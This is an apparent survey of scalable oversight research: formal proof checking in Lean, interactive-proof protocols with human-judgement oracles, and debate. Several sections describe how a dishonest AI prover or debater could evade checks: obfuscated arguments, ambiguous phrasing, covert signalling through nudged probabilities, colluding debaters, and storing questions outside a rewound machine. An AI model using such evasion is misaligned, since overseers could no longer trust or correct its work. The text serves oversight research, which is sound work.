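A second AI, or critic, can thus prove that a flaw exists, but the overseer wanted to know that none does. Another participant in the thread objected that fixing one reported flaw after another never shows that none remain. The critic's failure to find a flaw is still evidence if the overseer knows how often it misses them. Suppose half of all submissions have a flaw and the critic finds one in 90% of those. When it reports nothing, the probability of a flaw drops from 50% to about 9%. The overseer can estimate the critic's miss rate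 by planting flaws, but only flaws that somebody knows how to make, and a more capable system may hide flaws that are harder to find.

Christiano then asked for an example of a security hole that is hard to confirm even after someone points it out. Wentworth replied that people would mostly fail to notice such holes, so the lack of known examples is very weak evidence that they are rare. Christiano answered that difficulty comes in degrees, so researchers can look for flaws that take one, ten or a hundred hours to confirm. He added that in software, someone who fails to convince others by argument can also prove the flaw by carrying out the attack. He had looked at entries to a contest for hiding malicious behaviour in innocent-looking C code, and found that laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly quickly once someone explained them.

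An old mistake in mathematics supports both Christiano and Wentworth. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map. Nearly everyone who read it thought it was sound until 1890, when Percy Heawood drew a map on which Kempe's method fails. Checking Heawood's example was far easier than finding it, as Christiano would expect. But finding it took eleven years, even though Kempe had not tried to hide anything. Christiano's argument makes a strong case for using critics. Wentworth's doubt applies when a critic finds nothing, because there may still be a flaw that no available AI can find.

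Wentworth returned to the dispute in 2024 with *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, which argues that people cannot safely hand over the work of making AI safe if even one property is both necessary for survival and hard to verify. One of his candidates is the absence of strategic deception. A commenter objected that Wentworth's opponents claim only that verification is easier than generation, not that it is easy. The weaker claim is enough for ordinary purchases, since a buyer still benefits from a refrigerator with hidden defects if building a better one would cost more. But when one missed flaw could be fatal, verification has to be reliable in absolute terms.

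### Outputs that carry a proof

Instead of relying on a critic's failure to find a flaw, the overseer can accept only outputs that come with a formal proof. There may be no general method for deciding whether a program has a property, but checking whether a given text is a proof of that property is mechanical. Requiring a proof turns the universal claim that no flaw exists into the existential claim that a valid proof exists, because one valid proof covers every case.

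The Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture is a recent success for this method. It concerns polynomials of degree d in any number of 0-or-1 variables, whose values stay between 0 and 1. The influence of a variable is the change in the polynomial's value when that variable flips, squared and averaged over all inputs. For example, in

f = 0.1 + 0.5x₄ + 0.2x₁x₂ + 0.1x₃,

flipping x₄ always changes the value by 0.5, so its influence is 0.25. Flipping x₃ changes the value by 0.1, so its influence is only 0.01. The conjecture holds that if the polynomial's value varies at all, some variable has an influence of at least a fixed power of v/d, where v is the variance of the value. It implies that on yes-or-no questions about most random inputs, a quantum computer cannot get by with exponentially fewer reads of the data than an ordinary one.

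Testing any number of polynomials could not prove the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, though a single polynomial without an influential variable could have refuted it. The startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) announced a proof on 6 November in *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026). Its research system, which ran a non-public Anthropic model, found the proof on the third day of a run. Lean accepted every step. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, Aaronson (2026) wrote that he had not yet understood the proof but believed it because it had a Lean certificate and human experts had gone through it. An earlier attempted proof, which he had blogged about in 2019, turned out to be wrong.

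Later that month, Levent Alpöge used Anthropic models to prove the generalised Riemann hypothesis. The proof is 17.4 million lines of Lean (Aaronson 2026, *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*). A person reading one line a second for eight hours a day would need about 600 days to read it. The hypothesis is also universal, so the some ten trillion cases that computers had checked before the proof did not settle it.

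The method also works for programs. *My Lean 4 Experience and the Future of Software* (2026) describes lean-zip, a file-compression library that the Lean developer Kim Morrison built with Anthropic's Claude Code in about two months. Its main theorem is that for every input under one gibibyte (about a billion bytes), compressing and then decompressing returns the original exactly. No set of tests could establish this, because the number of such inputs has more than two billion digits.

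A proof covers only what its theorem states. This theorem, taken alone, would also hold for a program that "compressed" files by copying them unchanged. It also does not cover the software around the library. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) reports that 105 million automated test runs found no memory errors in the application code, but did find two bugs that the proofs did not cover. One, in the runtime that Lean programs depend on, was a buffer overflow, a kind of error that attackers often exploit.

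The checker is itself a program that may have a flaw. According to the release notes from Lean (2026), a bug in the kernel, the part of Lean that checks each step, let a malicious program get a proof of any statement accepted. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers, that exploited this bug (*Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*). Lean's developers released a fix one hour after receiving a report. A separate checker, nanoda, did not have this bug but had a different one, and Kumar showed that a single false proof could exploit both.

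An overseer who relies on proofs therefore still has to trust that one small program has no flaw, but many people can inspect that program, and the overseer can use it for every later output.

### Plans without a formal statement

PSI's system had a precise statement to prove, which mathematicians had studied for 18 years. For most plans and actions, nobody has written such a statement. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth imagines an AI that gives him a proof that a certain refrigerator is the best one for him by his own long-term values. The proof must start from assumptions about his values, and he doesn't understand those values well enough to tell right assumptions from wrong ones. As another participant pointed out, more computing power would not help, because nobody can describe a procedure, however slow, that would answer the question.

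Wentworth says that formally stating what a customer wants from software often takes at least as much work as writing it. Plans are harder still, because their effects depend on how people and institutions react. A proof that a plan harms nobody would need a definition of harm and a model of the world, and it would hold only as far as both were right. One reply in the earlier thread suggests that checking whether some actions are the first half of a plan to take over the world may be a PSPACE problem, like perfect play in a long game.

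Overseers can still state and prove narrower claims, for instance that a program writes only to one folder or that a plan never costs more than £10,000. Often they can enforce the limit instead. A participant in that thread notes that most websites don't let users post raw HTML, the code that web pages consist of, because it is hard to check that a piece of it is harmless. They offer a simpler format with fewer ways to do damage. Such restrictions also block some useful work, and they leave open any harm that a system can do by permitted means, such as a fraudulent invoice sent by an AI system that can only send email.

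## When the standard is human judgement

Most contracts, plans and reports have no formal statement to prove, so the only standard is a competent person's judgement. A lawyer can usually tell whether a clause protects a client, but nobody can write that judgement as a program. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) point out in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that even single characters matter in laws and contracts, and that misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions of dollars.

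Researchers model the lawyer as an oracle, a black box that answers questions. The same model covers a web search, a sensor or a laboratory test. The AI system can query the oracle too. Brown-Cohen and colleagues explain that in practice it predicts what people would say from its training, which takes no human time, whereas a person must answer each of the verifier's queries. The aim is therefore to limit the number of questions the verifier asks.

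### Why the classical theorems fail

A theorem about proofs relativizes if it stays true when every party can query the same oracle, whatever that oracle is. The UK AI Security Institute's alignment team, quoted by Chen and colleagues, holds that an interactive proof result must relativize to be relevant to AI safety. IP = PSPACE, the theorem that establishes what a single prover can prove to an efficient verifier, does not relativize.

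The problem is that the verifier in the sumcheck protocol replaces true-or-false variables with random numbers such as 5 and 7. Suppose a contract has two optional clauses. Let x be 1 if the first clause is included and 0 if it is not, and define y the same way for the second. Let h(x, y) be 1 if a lawyer would accept the resulting contract and 0 if not. In the last step of the protocol, the verifier needs the value of h(5, 7), which a lawyer can't provide because a clause is either in the contract or out of it.

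The verifier could extend h to a polynomial and work out the value from answers the lawyer can give:

h(5, 7) = 24·h(0, 0) − 30·h(1, 0) − 28·h(0, 1) + 35·h(1, 1).

But this requires all four possible answers, and with 300 optional clauses it would require about 2 × 10⁹⁰. When the problem is an explicit formula, the verifier doesn't need all the answers because it can substitute 5 and 7 directly into the formula's polynomial, but nobody has such a formula for a lawyer's judgement.

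The proof of MIP = NEXP, the theorem about two separated provers, uses the same kind of polynomial and breaks down at the same point. No other proof could extend the theorems to all oracles, because with some oracles they are false. In 1994 Chang and colleagues proved that IP is almost surely smaller than PSPACE with a random oracle, which in effect tosses a coin to answer each new question and gives the same answer if the question is repeated.

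Provers who compete can win the lost power back. In a debate about a PSPACE problem, the two sides take turns choosing values for the variables, one trying to make a formula true and the other trying to make it false. When they finish, every variable is 0 or 1, so the verifier only has to ask the lawyer about a contract that somebody could actually write. Larger classes need stronger forms of competition:

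| Class of problems | Provers needed without an oracle | Provers needed with any oracle |
|---|---|---|
| PSPACE | One prover | Two competing provers |
| NEXP | Two provers who can't communicate | Two competing provers who can cross-examine each other |
| RE | Two provers who share entangled particles | Two competing provers who can point into a table of unlimited size |

Cross-examination, which Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano introduced in 2020, lets one debater ask the other a series of questions. The other debater must answer each question without seeing the earlier ones, which commits them to one consistent story, even if it is far too long to write down. The last row is of theoretical interest only, since no computer has unlimited memory. The right-hand column also assumes more about the provers, because competing provers must really oppose each other, whereas separated provers may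 both be dishonest.

### How many judgements one prover can save

*Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist* (Barbara, Chiesa and Guan, 2024) proves that for every time limit t, some computation of about t steps with a random oracle has no single-prover protocol in which the verifier makes only o(t) queries (a vanishing fraction of t as t grows). This holds even if the prover and verifier can exchange as many messages as they like and the protocol only has to withstand provers with limited computing power.

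For example, suppose a contract of 10,000 clauses is acceptable only if a lawyer would approve every one, and the prover claims that a bad clause is fine. If the verifier asks the lawyer about 100 clauses chosen at random, it misses the bad one 99% of the time. Questioning the prover cleverly doesn't improve these odds, because a dishonest prover can behave exactly as an honest one would if the lawyer approved of everything. Until the verifier asks the lawyer about the bad clause, the conversation is identical to one about a flawless contract, which the verifier has to accept. In that conversation the verifier asks about only 100 of the 10,000 clauses, so there is at least one clause it asks about at most 1% of the time. If that clause is the bad one, the verifier accepts the contract at least 99% of the time.

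Barbara and colleagues use a different rule for the theorem, because 10,000 coin tosses would almost never all come up "approve" and the verifier could reject without any proof. They compute whether the number of yes answers in a group is odd or even, so reversing any single answer reverses the verdict, whatever the other answers are.

Human judgements follow patterns, unlike the answers of a random oracle. A lawyer who approves one clause will probably approve a near copy of it, and a protocol could exploit such patterns. The theorem rules out only a protocol that works for every judge, so one that relies on these patterns may still be possible. Chen and colleagues suggest further work on judges whose decisions a machine learning model can learn. But the overseer would need to know the patterns well enough to rely on them, and a dishonest prover would look for clauses where they don't hold.

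### Computations that tolerate false answers

Verification is much easier if a few false answers can't change the verdict. A computation is ε-robust if its output stays the same whenever at most a fraction ε of its oracle answers are wrong. Suppose a contract with 10,000 clauses counts as readable if ordinary readers would find 80% of them clear, but they would find only 70% clear. To get the contract accepted, a prover would have to lie about 1,000 clauses, and random checks would soon find one of the lies. Even if a wrong verdict requires only slightly more than 1% of the answers to be false, 300 random checks will find a false one about 95% of the time. The same 300 checks would be enough for a contract with a million clauses.

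Chen and colleagues think robustness is a natural assumption because people make mistakes, so a verdict that depends on a few human answers doesn't mean much. They also suggest that many tasks could be made robust by rephrasing questions or asking several people and taking the majority answer.

Redundancy of this kind protects against honest mistakes, but it doesn't help much against a prover who chooses where to lie. If each of the 10,000 clauses goes to many reviewers and every clause must pass, the prover only has to falsify half the answers about one clause, which is one answer in 20,000 however many reviewers there are. The verifier would need about 60,000 random checks for a 95% chance of finding a false answer, six times as many as it would take to check every clause once. The contract with a misplaced comma, the field's standard example, is therefore a poor candidate for these methods.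 The methods suit verdicts that add up many small judgements, such as whether a long report is mostly accurate.

### One prover and a fingerprint

For robust computations, Chen and colleagues construct several protocols that need no second prover. The cheapest works as follows, with ε = 1% and the 10,000 clauses of the readability example:

1. The prover carries out the whole review and lists all 10,000 questions with their answers.
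2. The prover condenses the list into a short fingerprint and sends it to the verifier. It uses a hash tree, which scrambles the entries into short codes, combines the codes in pairs, and repeats this until one code is left. The prover can later reveal any entry and show, with about 14 codes, that it belongs to the fingerprint. Changing an entry afterwards would mean finding two inputs with the same code, which should be infeasible.
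3. The prover convinces the verifier that it knows a list which matches the fingerprint and which leads to the claimed verdict if its answers are right. This step involves no human judgement, so a classical protocol from 1992, due to Joe Kilian, can handle it.
4. The verifier picks 2/ε = 200 entries at random and has the prover reveal them. It puts those questions to people and rejects if any answer differs from the list.

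The order matters, because a prover who knew which entries the verifier would pick could answer those honestly and lie about the rest. If more than 1% of the answers are false, the 200 checks miss them all about 13% of the time. Three runs of the protocol reduce this to about 0.2%.

An honest AI system could fail the last step. Suppose it predicts people's answers correctly 98% of the time. Its chance of getting through 200 checks with no mismatches is then less than 2%, so a verifier that rejects any mismatch would nearly always reject a correct verdict. The verifier could allow a few mismatches, but only if the computation tolerates more errors than an honest system makes.

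Another version doesn't use the hash tree and is secure even against provers with unlimited computing power. It relies on an interactive proof of proximity, a protocol in which the verifier reads a few entries of a long list and rejects any list that differs in many places from every valid one. The verifier asks people the questions in those entries, and the prover then proves that they were the right questions to ask.

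This takes extra care when later questions depend on earlier answers, because a dishonest prover could switch between several nearly valid lists. The prover must therefore send checksums at the start, which tie it to one list, and the verifier works back from the last layer of questions to the first. This makes more work for the verifier, which needs more human judgements as the number of layers grows and more computing time as the number of questions grows.

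### Rewinding the prover

*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* reduces this work by using the verifier's control over the machine that runs the prover:

1. The verifier reads the procedure once and stores a compact representation of it for later use.
2. The prover runs the procedure and fixes a long coded record of the run, including every oracle answer. It doesn't send the record. The code makes the records of any two different runs differ in many places.
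3. The verifier saves a snapshot of the prover at this moment.
4. The verifier asks for one symbol of the record, restores the snapshot, and asks for another.
5. From a small number of symbols, over several rounds, the verifier checks that the record is close to that of a valid run with the claimed verdict.
6. The verifier picks some of the oracle questions at random, recovers each question and its recorded answer with the prover's help, and puts the questions to the oracle. It rejects if an answer differs.

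After each restoration, the prover has no memory of the verifier's earlier questions, so it can't fit one answer to another. Its possible replies are as fixed as if it had written them all down in advance. Rewinding can therefore replace the hash tree, and the guarantee holds even against provers with unlimited computing power. The paper counts this as an advantage because AI is straining cryptographic assumptions. It cites the AI results against the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which were still under review when the paper appeared, and a faster attack, conditional on those results, on the problem behind elliptic-curve cryptography.

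The guarantee fails if the prover can store anything that the verifier doesn't rewind. For example, an AI system could save the earlier questions to an outside server and read them back after the verifier restores it. The verifier therefore has to isolate the machine completely during the check, which may be hard for an agent whose work depends on live internet access.

The preliminary trial used a small image classifier as the oracle instead of a person. The classifier was given six pixels of a handwritten digit and identified the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. The computation covered between 2⁸ and 2²⁶ (about 67 million) such views of one image and reported whether the classifier assigned most of them to a given digit. Across this range, the verifier made a median of about 76 oracle queries and had at most about a one-in-a-trillion chance of accepting a false result. At the largest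 size, the verifier took about an eighth as long as running the computation directly would have. The prover took about 60 times as long as a direct run.

These savings depended on favourable conditions. The researchers chose 50 images on which the computation was correct and at least 12.5% robust, with a median robustness of about 30%. They calculated robustness by counting how many answers would have to change, which an overseer can't do without collecting all the answers. A majority vote is also easy to check without a prover, since with a margin this large, about 150 random views would settle it with the same chance of error. The trial shows that the protocol can run with a reasonable amount of work, but the prover's help would matter more in a computation where later questions depend on earlier answers, because simple sampling doesn't work there.

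### Databases and signed answers

If the oracle is a database and not a person, even a computation that isn't robust can be checked efficiently. Anyone with the data can extend it to a polynomial, which has values at 5 and 7, where a lawyer has no answer. In another protocol by Chen and colleagues, the prover commits to one polynomial that encodes all its questions and another that encodes all the answers. The verifier compares the two at one random point, using a single query to the extended database. Since two different polynomials of low degree agree at few points, the verifier will almost certainly catch a false answer. Somebody the verifier trusts still has to compute the extension, which generally takes a pass through all the data.

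*Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) proposes that the oracle sign its answers. A doctor or laboratory attaches a digital signature to each question and answer, and the prover then shows that it holds a valid signature for every answer it used. The verifier doesn't have to repeat the questions, and the verdict can depend on every answer. But only the signer can produce the signatures, so a lawyer would still have to judge all 10,000 clauses before the AI system could prove anything. Signatures save the most work when the judgements already exist, as with laboratory results on file.

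The same paper examines whether an overseer can check work on confidential data without seeing the data. For example, a company might want to convince a partner that a molecule passes every test in a series without revealing its structure. Without signed answers, this is impossible in general, even if the verifier may work much longer than the tests take. A dishonest company could pick a structure at random and act as though it had passed. The partner could catch the lie only by asking the laboratory about that structure, which the partner doesn't know. The paper extends this result to debate and shows that signed answers make private checking possible.

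### Debate with one truthful side

Debate requires neither robustness nor signatures, because an honest opponent will point to the bad clause. In the contract of 10,000 clauses, one AI system claims that every clause is acceptable, and the other replies that clause 7,341 is not. The lawyer reads that clause and decides the debate, and the first system wins if the clause is acceptable. The lawyer has to make only one judgement, but the verdict depends on that single clause.

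Brown-Cohen and colleagues extend this to any polynomial-time computation that consults human judgement, under suitable assumptions. The number of human judgements stays constant however long the computation is. The honest side never has to do much more work than the computation itself takes, even if the dishonest side has unlimited computing power. They also cover judges whose answers vary at random, and they checked their main theorem for that case in Lean. People judge debates only during training. Once the system is in use, it accepts the first model's output unless the second model objects.

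How much of a debate the judge must read is the subject of Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*. They define debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits that a judge has to inspect to reach the right verdict. Their method treats the problem as a circuit, a network of gates that each combine two bits into one:

1. Alice, the first debater, writes down the output of every gate.
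2. Bob, the second, either accepts or names one gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs.
3. The judge reads which gate Bob named, then reads Alice's output for that gate and its two inputs, and checks them.

In a circuit of 2²⁰ gates (about a million), naming a gate takes 20 bits and checking it takes 3 more, so the judge reads 23 bits.

The method also shortens other debates. If a judge would normally need a long calculation to decide who won, Alice writes out that calculation too, and Bob points to an error in it. For every problem that debate can decide efficiently, the judge then has to inspect only O(log n) bits, where n is the length of the input. These problems are exactly the class PSPACE/poly, which contains the problems solvable in polynomial space with a hint of polynomial length that depends only on n.

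No method can do much better in general. A judge who reads ℓ bits, choosing each based on the bits already read, can look at no more than 2^ℓ different positions across all possible inputs. So if the answer depends on every bit of a million-bit input, the judge has to read at least 20 bits.

These figures measure bits, not effort. If the disputed step is a judgement about a clause, a person still has to read the clause and understand enough of the contract to assess it. The model also assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power, so an honest Bob always finds the error. Real systems may miss it, and a dishonest debater can deliberately construct an argument whose flaw is impractical to find.

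Assuming that one side is truthful is a strong assumption. Chen and colleagues object that training has to give the debaters the right incentives, that the debaters need equal abilities, and that truthfulness is the better strategy only if lying is harder than refuting a lie. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* adds that overseers need these methods most when they don't know whether they can trust any AI model. If both debaters act to get a bad contract approved, the second raises no objection and no lawyer reads any of it. So debate replaces the problem of checking the work with that of making sure at least one capable system will expose its flaws. That may be easier, since the overseer can reward a system for every flaw that people confirm.

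### Conclusions that hinge on every step

Without a truthful opponent, an overseer has no efficient way to check a conclusion that depends on every judgement behind it, such as a 40-step legal opinion that fails if any step fails. Lean can check every step of an argument in formal mathematics. But arguments in law, medicine or engineering usually include steps that need a person's judgement, and an argument that a new system is safe to use may depend on all of those judgements.

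All these protocols also assume that the verifier has a description of the computation and lacks only the time to carry it out. In the contract example, someone has decided what to ask about each clause and how to combine the answers. A company that asks an AI system whether to enter a new market has no such list of questions. If the system supplies the list, it also chooses the standard for judging its own advice. Chen and colleagues leave open whether any protocol can work when the verifier can't describe the task.

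Debate doesn't remove this difficulty. Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2023) say a key limitation is that the debaters must be able to write out reasoning that people could judge to be correct with enough careful analysis. For some questions nobody knows how to produce such reasoning, and for others people's considered answers are wrong or disputed.

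## Arguments whose flaw the honest side cannot find

Debate lets a judge settle a long argument by examining a single step, but only if the honest side can point to a wrong step. The theorem by Irving and colleagues assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, who can always find one. A dishonest debater facing a real opponent can use an obfuscated argument, which is a false argument broken into so many plausible steps that nobody can efficiently find the wrong one.

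### The physics debates

A team at OpenAI ran into the problem in 2019 while testing debate on people, as Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe in *Writeup*, a progress report. One person honestly defended the right answer to a physics puzzle, another defended a wrong answer, and a judge who knew less physics had to choose between them. The question in one puzzle was whether the water level falls, stays the same or rises when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside melts. The team wanted judges to choose correctly more than 90% of the time within ten minutes.

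Free-form debates fell short of this, even with able judges who spent about an hour. Dishonest debaters ignored questions, pretended to misunderstand them or changed the subject. The team then made the debaters split their arguments into short claims and take one disputed claim into each new round, so that the judge had only a narrow point to decide at the end. Dishonest debaters responded by using ambiguous phrases. For example, when air escapes from an iceberg, "the iceberg's displacement increases" is true of the ice alone but false of the ice and air together, and a debater could switch meanings depending on which part of the argument the other side attacked. Cross-examination helped the honest side catch a debater giving one phrase two meanings.

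The next problem had no such remedy. Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (2020) that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that neither side could find. As far as they could tell, this was possible for every physics question they had been studying.

### How to hide an error

The dishonest debater looks for a sub-claim that would probably be true if the answer were right and has about a 50% chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater asserts the sub-claim, asserts that it implies the answer, and then defends both in the same way.

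Barnes and Christiano also give a version in formal logic. Let F be a false claim, and let A, B and C be statements that are as likely to be true as false, as far as either debater can tell.

1. The debater claims "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these is false: the second if A is true, the first if A is false.
2. The debater supports "A" with two further claims: "if B, then A", and "if that is so, then A". When A is true, both hold. When A is false, exactly one fails, and which one depends on B.
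3. The debater splits "if A, then F" in the same way, using C.

One of the four resulting claims is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one. After ten levels of splitting there are 1,024 claims, and each has a 99.9% chance of being true. The opponent may be certain that F is false without knowing which claim to attack, because that depends on facts neither debater knows.

A second example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number published as a factoring challenge. A quick test shows that it is not prime but does not reveal its factors. A dishonest debater who says it is prime can pick a number X and claim that it has no factor below X and none above X. An opponent who could always tell which claim was false could find a factor by repeatedly narrowing the range, but nobody can factor RSA-2048.

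A judge can't reject every long argument that a critic says has an error somewhere, because a dishonest critic can say the same about a true argument. In the physics debates, honest arguments were long too. One had around 30 claims, with less than half of the argument written out. A judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a single claim to side with the honest debater.

Barnes and Christiano concede that a judge might not be fooled by the RSA example, since the proof that the primality test works looks nothing like a search for factors. A reader suggested that the honest side could generally start a second debate about whether the argument is suspicious. They agreed this was the obvious next step, but an expert's suspicion may rest on having solved many similar problems, which is hard to justify to a layperson. They had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the errors,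 so it remains unclear how often the trick would work.

They concluded that debaters limited to polynomial time can establish only claims in the complexity class MA, which is like NP except that the verifier may make random choices when checking the written proof. Debate had seemed to let an overseer judge claims in PSPACE, or in NEXP with cross-examination, but nearly all of that gain depended on debaters who could find any error.

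### Writing out every step

In doubly-efficient debate, a 2023 protocol that needs only a constant number of human judgements, the first debater has to write out the whole argument in steps that a person could judge. An honest opponent can therefore find any false step by going through them all.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) explains that, under this requirement, an AI system that writes code would have to document how and why every piece of that code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance.

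Barnes and Christiano point out that experts can be justifiably 90% confident of far more answers than they could prove to a layperson in a reasonable time. A radiologist who has seen thousands of scans may recognise a tumour at once, but an explicit argument from those scans to the diagnosis could be impractically long. An AI system that learned from even more data would have the same difficulty justifying its answers.

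### Making the claimant find the error

Prover-estimator debate, first published in 2025, keeps the splitting but changes who has to locate a mistake:

1. The prover, Alice, splits her claim into sub-claims.
2. The estimator, Bob, gives each sub-claim a probability of being true.
3. Alice picks a sub-claim and says that its probability is too high or too low. The debate continues on that sub-claim.

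Bob wins if Alice can't show that his probabilities are wrong. In the RSA example, he can assign a 50% probability to each of her two claims. Alice can't show that one of them should have a different probability, because she doesn't know where the factors are either.

Some true arguments also fail. Suppose Alice has an honest argument with 1,024 steps that must all hold, and Bob gives each step a probability of 99.9%. At those probabilities, one step could easily be false, which would make the whole argument fail. Alice can win only by showing that each step's probability should be 100%, and human judgement is rarely that precise. The protocol therefore works only for stable arguments, in which small changes to the probabilities of sub-claims have little effect on the conclusion. If a true claim has only unstable arguments, Alice loses. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the protocol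 can't distinguish true unstable arguments from false ones, and because a dishonest Alice still loses on average when her argument is unstable.

The guarantee also covers only the average over many questions, not each one, and Bob's winning strategy depends on Alice's. The July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the main theorem caused by how an earlier version defined stability. *Computational Complexity Theory*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute, lists several open problems. Bob needs more computing power than Alice, and the proof that a suitable Bob exists relies on an exponential-time algorithm. Most real arguments also contain at least one unstable step, such as the initial interpretation of the question, which the theorem assumes everyone already knows.

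### Objecting to a delicate argument

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives Bob a simpler job. He can object that Alice's conclusion depends too delicately on her sub-claims, and if he is right, she loses at once. Otherwise, he picks a sub-claim at random, and the debate continues on that sub-claim.

In their example, an AI system has written a social science paper and claims that a statistical assumption is justified because most published papers on the subject support it. Suppose there are 99 such papers and Alice says that 66 of them support the assumption. If most of the 99 don't support it, at most 49 do, so at least 17 of Alice's 66 entries are false. If Bob checks one of the 66 at random, he has about a 1/4 chance of catching a lie, and he doesn't need to know in advance where the lies are. But if Alice says that 50 of the 99 papers support the assumption,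 a single false entry would reverse the verdict. Bob would have to check all 50, so the rules let him reject the claim as too sensitive, even if it is true.

The measure of sensitivity is called fractional block sensitivity, written ρ. Bob gives each sub-claim a weight of zero or more. The weights must add up to at least 1 in every set of sub-claims where reversing all of Alice's answers would change her conclusion. ρ is the smallest total weight that meets this condition.

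- With 66 of 99 papers, Bob can give each of the 66 a weight of 1/17, for a total of about 3.9. With the same 2/3 majority among a large number of papers, ρ is 4.
- With 50 of 99 papers, each of the 50 needs a weight of 1, so ρ is 50.
- In a chain of steps that must all hold, ρ is the number of steps.

Bob picks each sub-claim with probability proportional to its weight. If Alice's conclusion is false, he picks a false sub-claim with probability at least 1/ρ.

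Whether a paper supports the assumption may itself be a hard question, and Alice then has to split it again. With d levels of splitting, each run of the debate has at least a 1/ρ^d chance of reaching a false claim that the judge can recognise, so catching a lie takes on the order of ρ^d runs. For ρ = 4 and d = 5, ρ^d is 1,024, and Bob needs about 3,070 runs for a 95% chance of catching a lie. Each run ends in at most one human judgement. A full search with 99 sub-claims at each level would cover 99⁵ claims, or about 9.5 billion.

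Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it treats human judgement as a black box. When the best way to split a claim has a sensitivity of ρ at every level, any protocol must ask the box at least a constant times ρ^d questions. However the checker chooses its questions, some set of false answers would reverse the verdict, and m questions would include any of them with probability at most m/ρ^d. In the example, a checker that is right 95% of the time, whether the claim is true or false, needs at least 922 questions. This bound holds even if Bob is honest and can see the whole argument, and it counts questions that Bob answers by predicting what a person would say. Doubly-efficient debate can work with one real human judgement, but its debaters would have to work through all 9.5 billion claims.

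This protocol handles the same problems as prover-estimator debate, with a stronger guarantee. It works on every question, and honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. But it saves nothing when an argument is a chain of steps that must all hold. If a legal opinion has 40 such steps, and each rests on 40 more, ρ^d is 1,600, the number of steps at the bottom.

Li and colleagues argue that people should distrust any conclusion that would change if a single imprecise judgement changed. This advice is sensible for weighing studies but doesn't help with universal claims, such as the claim that a piece of software has no security holes. Li and colleagues think a protocol could get past this limit by using Bob's own ability to solve the sub-problems, or by relying on some known structure in human judgement. Neither kind of protocol exists yet for these problems.

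### What a correct verdict leaves open

A debater who wins honestly may have many arguments to choose from, and that choice can affect what else the judge comes to believe. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) gives the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. The bridge is unsafe, and the debater who says so wins honestly, but that debater can select evidence that hints at neglected maintenance, which nobody asked the judge to consider. The judge reaches the correct verdict and also comes to believe that maintenance was neglected, which no opponent had reason to challenge.

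Holland and colleagues prove a related result for the form of doubly-efficient debate in which human answers vary at random. One debater reports a probability for each step, and the opponent objects only if a report is clearly off. The first debater can shift every report slightly up or down to signal a hidden fact and still win almost as often. The amount of information it can send this way grows with the number of steps and the square of the size of the shift.

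Under the theorem, the nudges can be at most about 0.04 percentage points. If every step were an even coin toss, someone counting the results would need about six million steps to read a yes-or-no fact with 98% reliability. Ordinary language gives a debater much more freedom than this, so the bridge example, which the theorem doesn't cover, is probably the more serious worry.

They also offer a partial remedy that lets the opponent object to a steady drift across the last W reports. With W = 100, this can detect nudges about a tenth the size of the smallest ones that a check on single reports can detect. The verifier must do more work to audit the longer stretch, and the remedy doesn't restrict which true evidence a debater presents.

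### Experiments with human judges

All of these protocols end with a person judging a small claim, and even that is difficult. Zhang and colleagues describe a 2020 experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges flagged some invalid arguments, but their verdicts on single steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable.

Most later experiments use a few short turns and no splitting. They often compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI system or person argues for one answer, right or wrong, and the judge asks questions. In early human trials, judges answered questions about a story they couldn't see, while debaters could quote from it. According to the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, the researchers hired half of New York University's debate team for these trials.

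Michael and colleagues (2023) found that debate beat consultancy when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't. Khan and colleagues (2024) found that debates between stronger models helped weaker judges in the same situation. But Kenton and colleagues (2024) found that debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone when there was no hidden text. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) review these studies in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*.

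*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested people with mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 on factual claims about it. Carro and colleagues tested 507 people on ten little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life. They chose participants so that about half began with a false belief about the topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposing statements, each taking three turns of up to 100 words. The table gives the share of correct answers before and after the exchange.

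| Judges | Format | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, COVID-19 claims | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| People, COVID-19 claims | Consultancy | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| People, little-known developments | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People, little-known developments | Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |

Debate helped in both experiments, while consultancy did not. But 57.6% accuracy is modestly better than guessing between two statements, and far below the 90% that the OpenAI team wanted. An argument of a thousand steps also cannot fit into six turns of 100 words, so these results provide little evidence about obfuscation.

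Combining several people's verdicts worked better. When Carro and colleagues weighted votes by the judges' confidence, group accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Confidence was also informative for individual judgements. Those with a stated confidence of at least 85 out of 100 were right 75% of the time, although only 27.6% of judgements were that confident.

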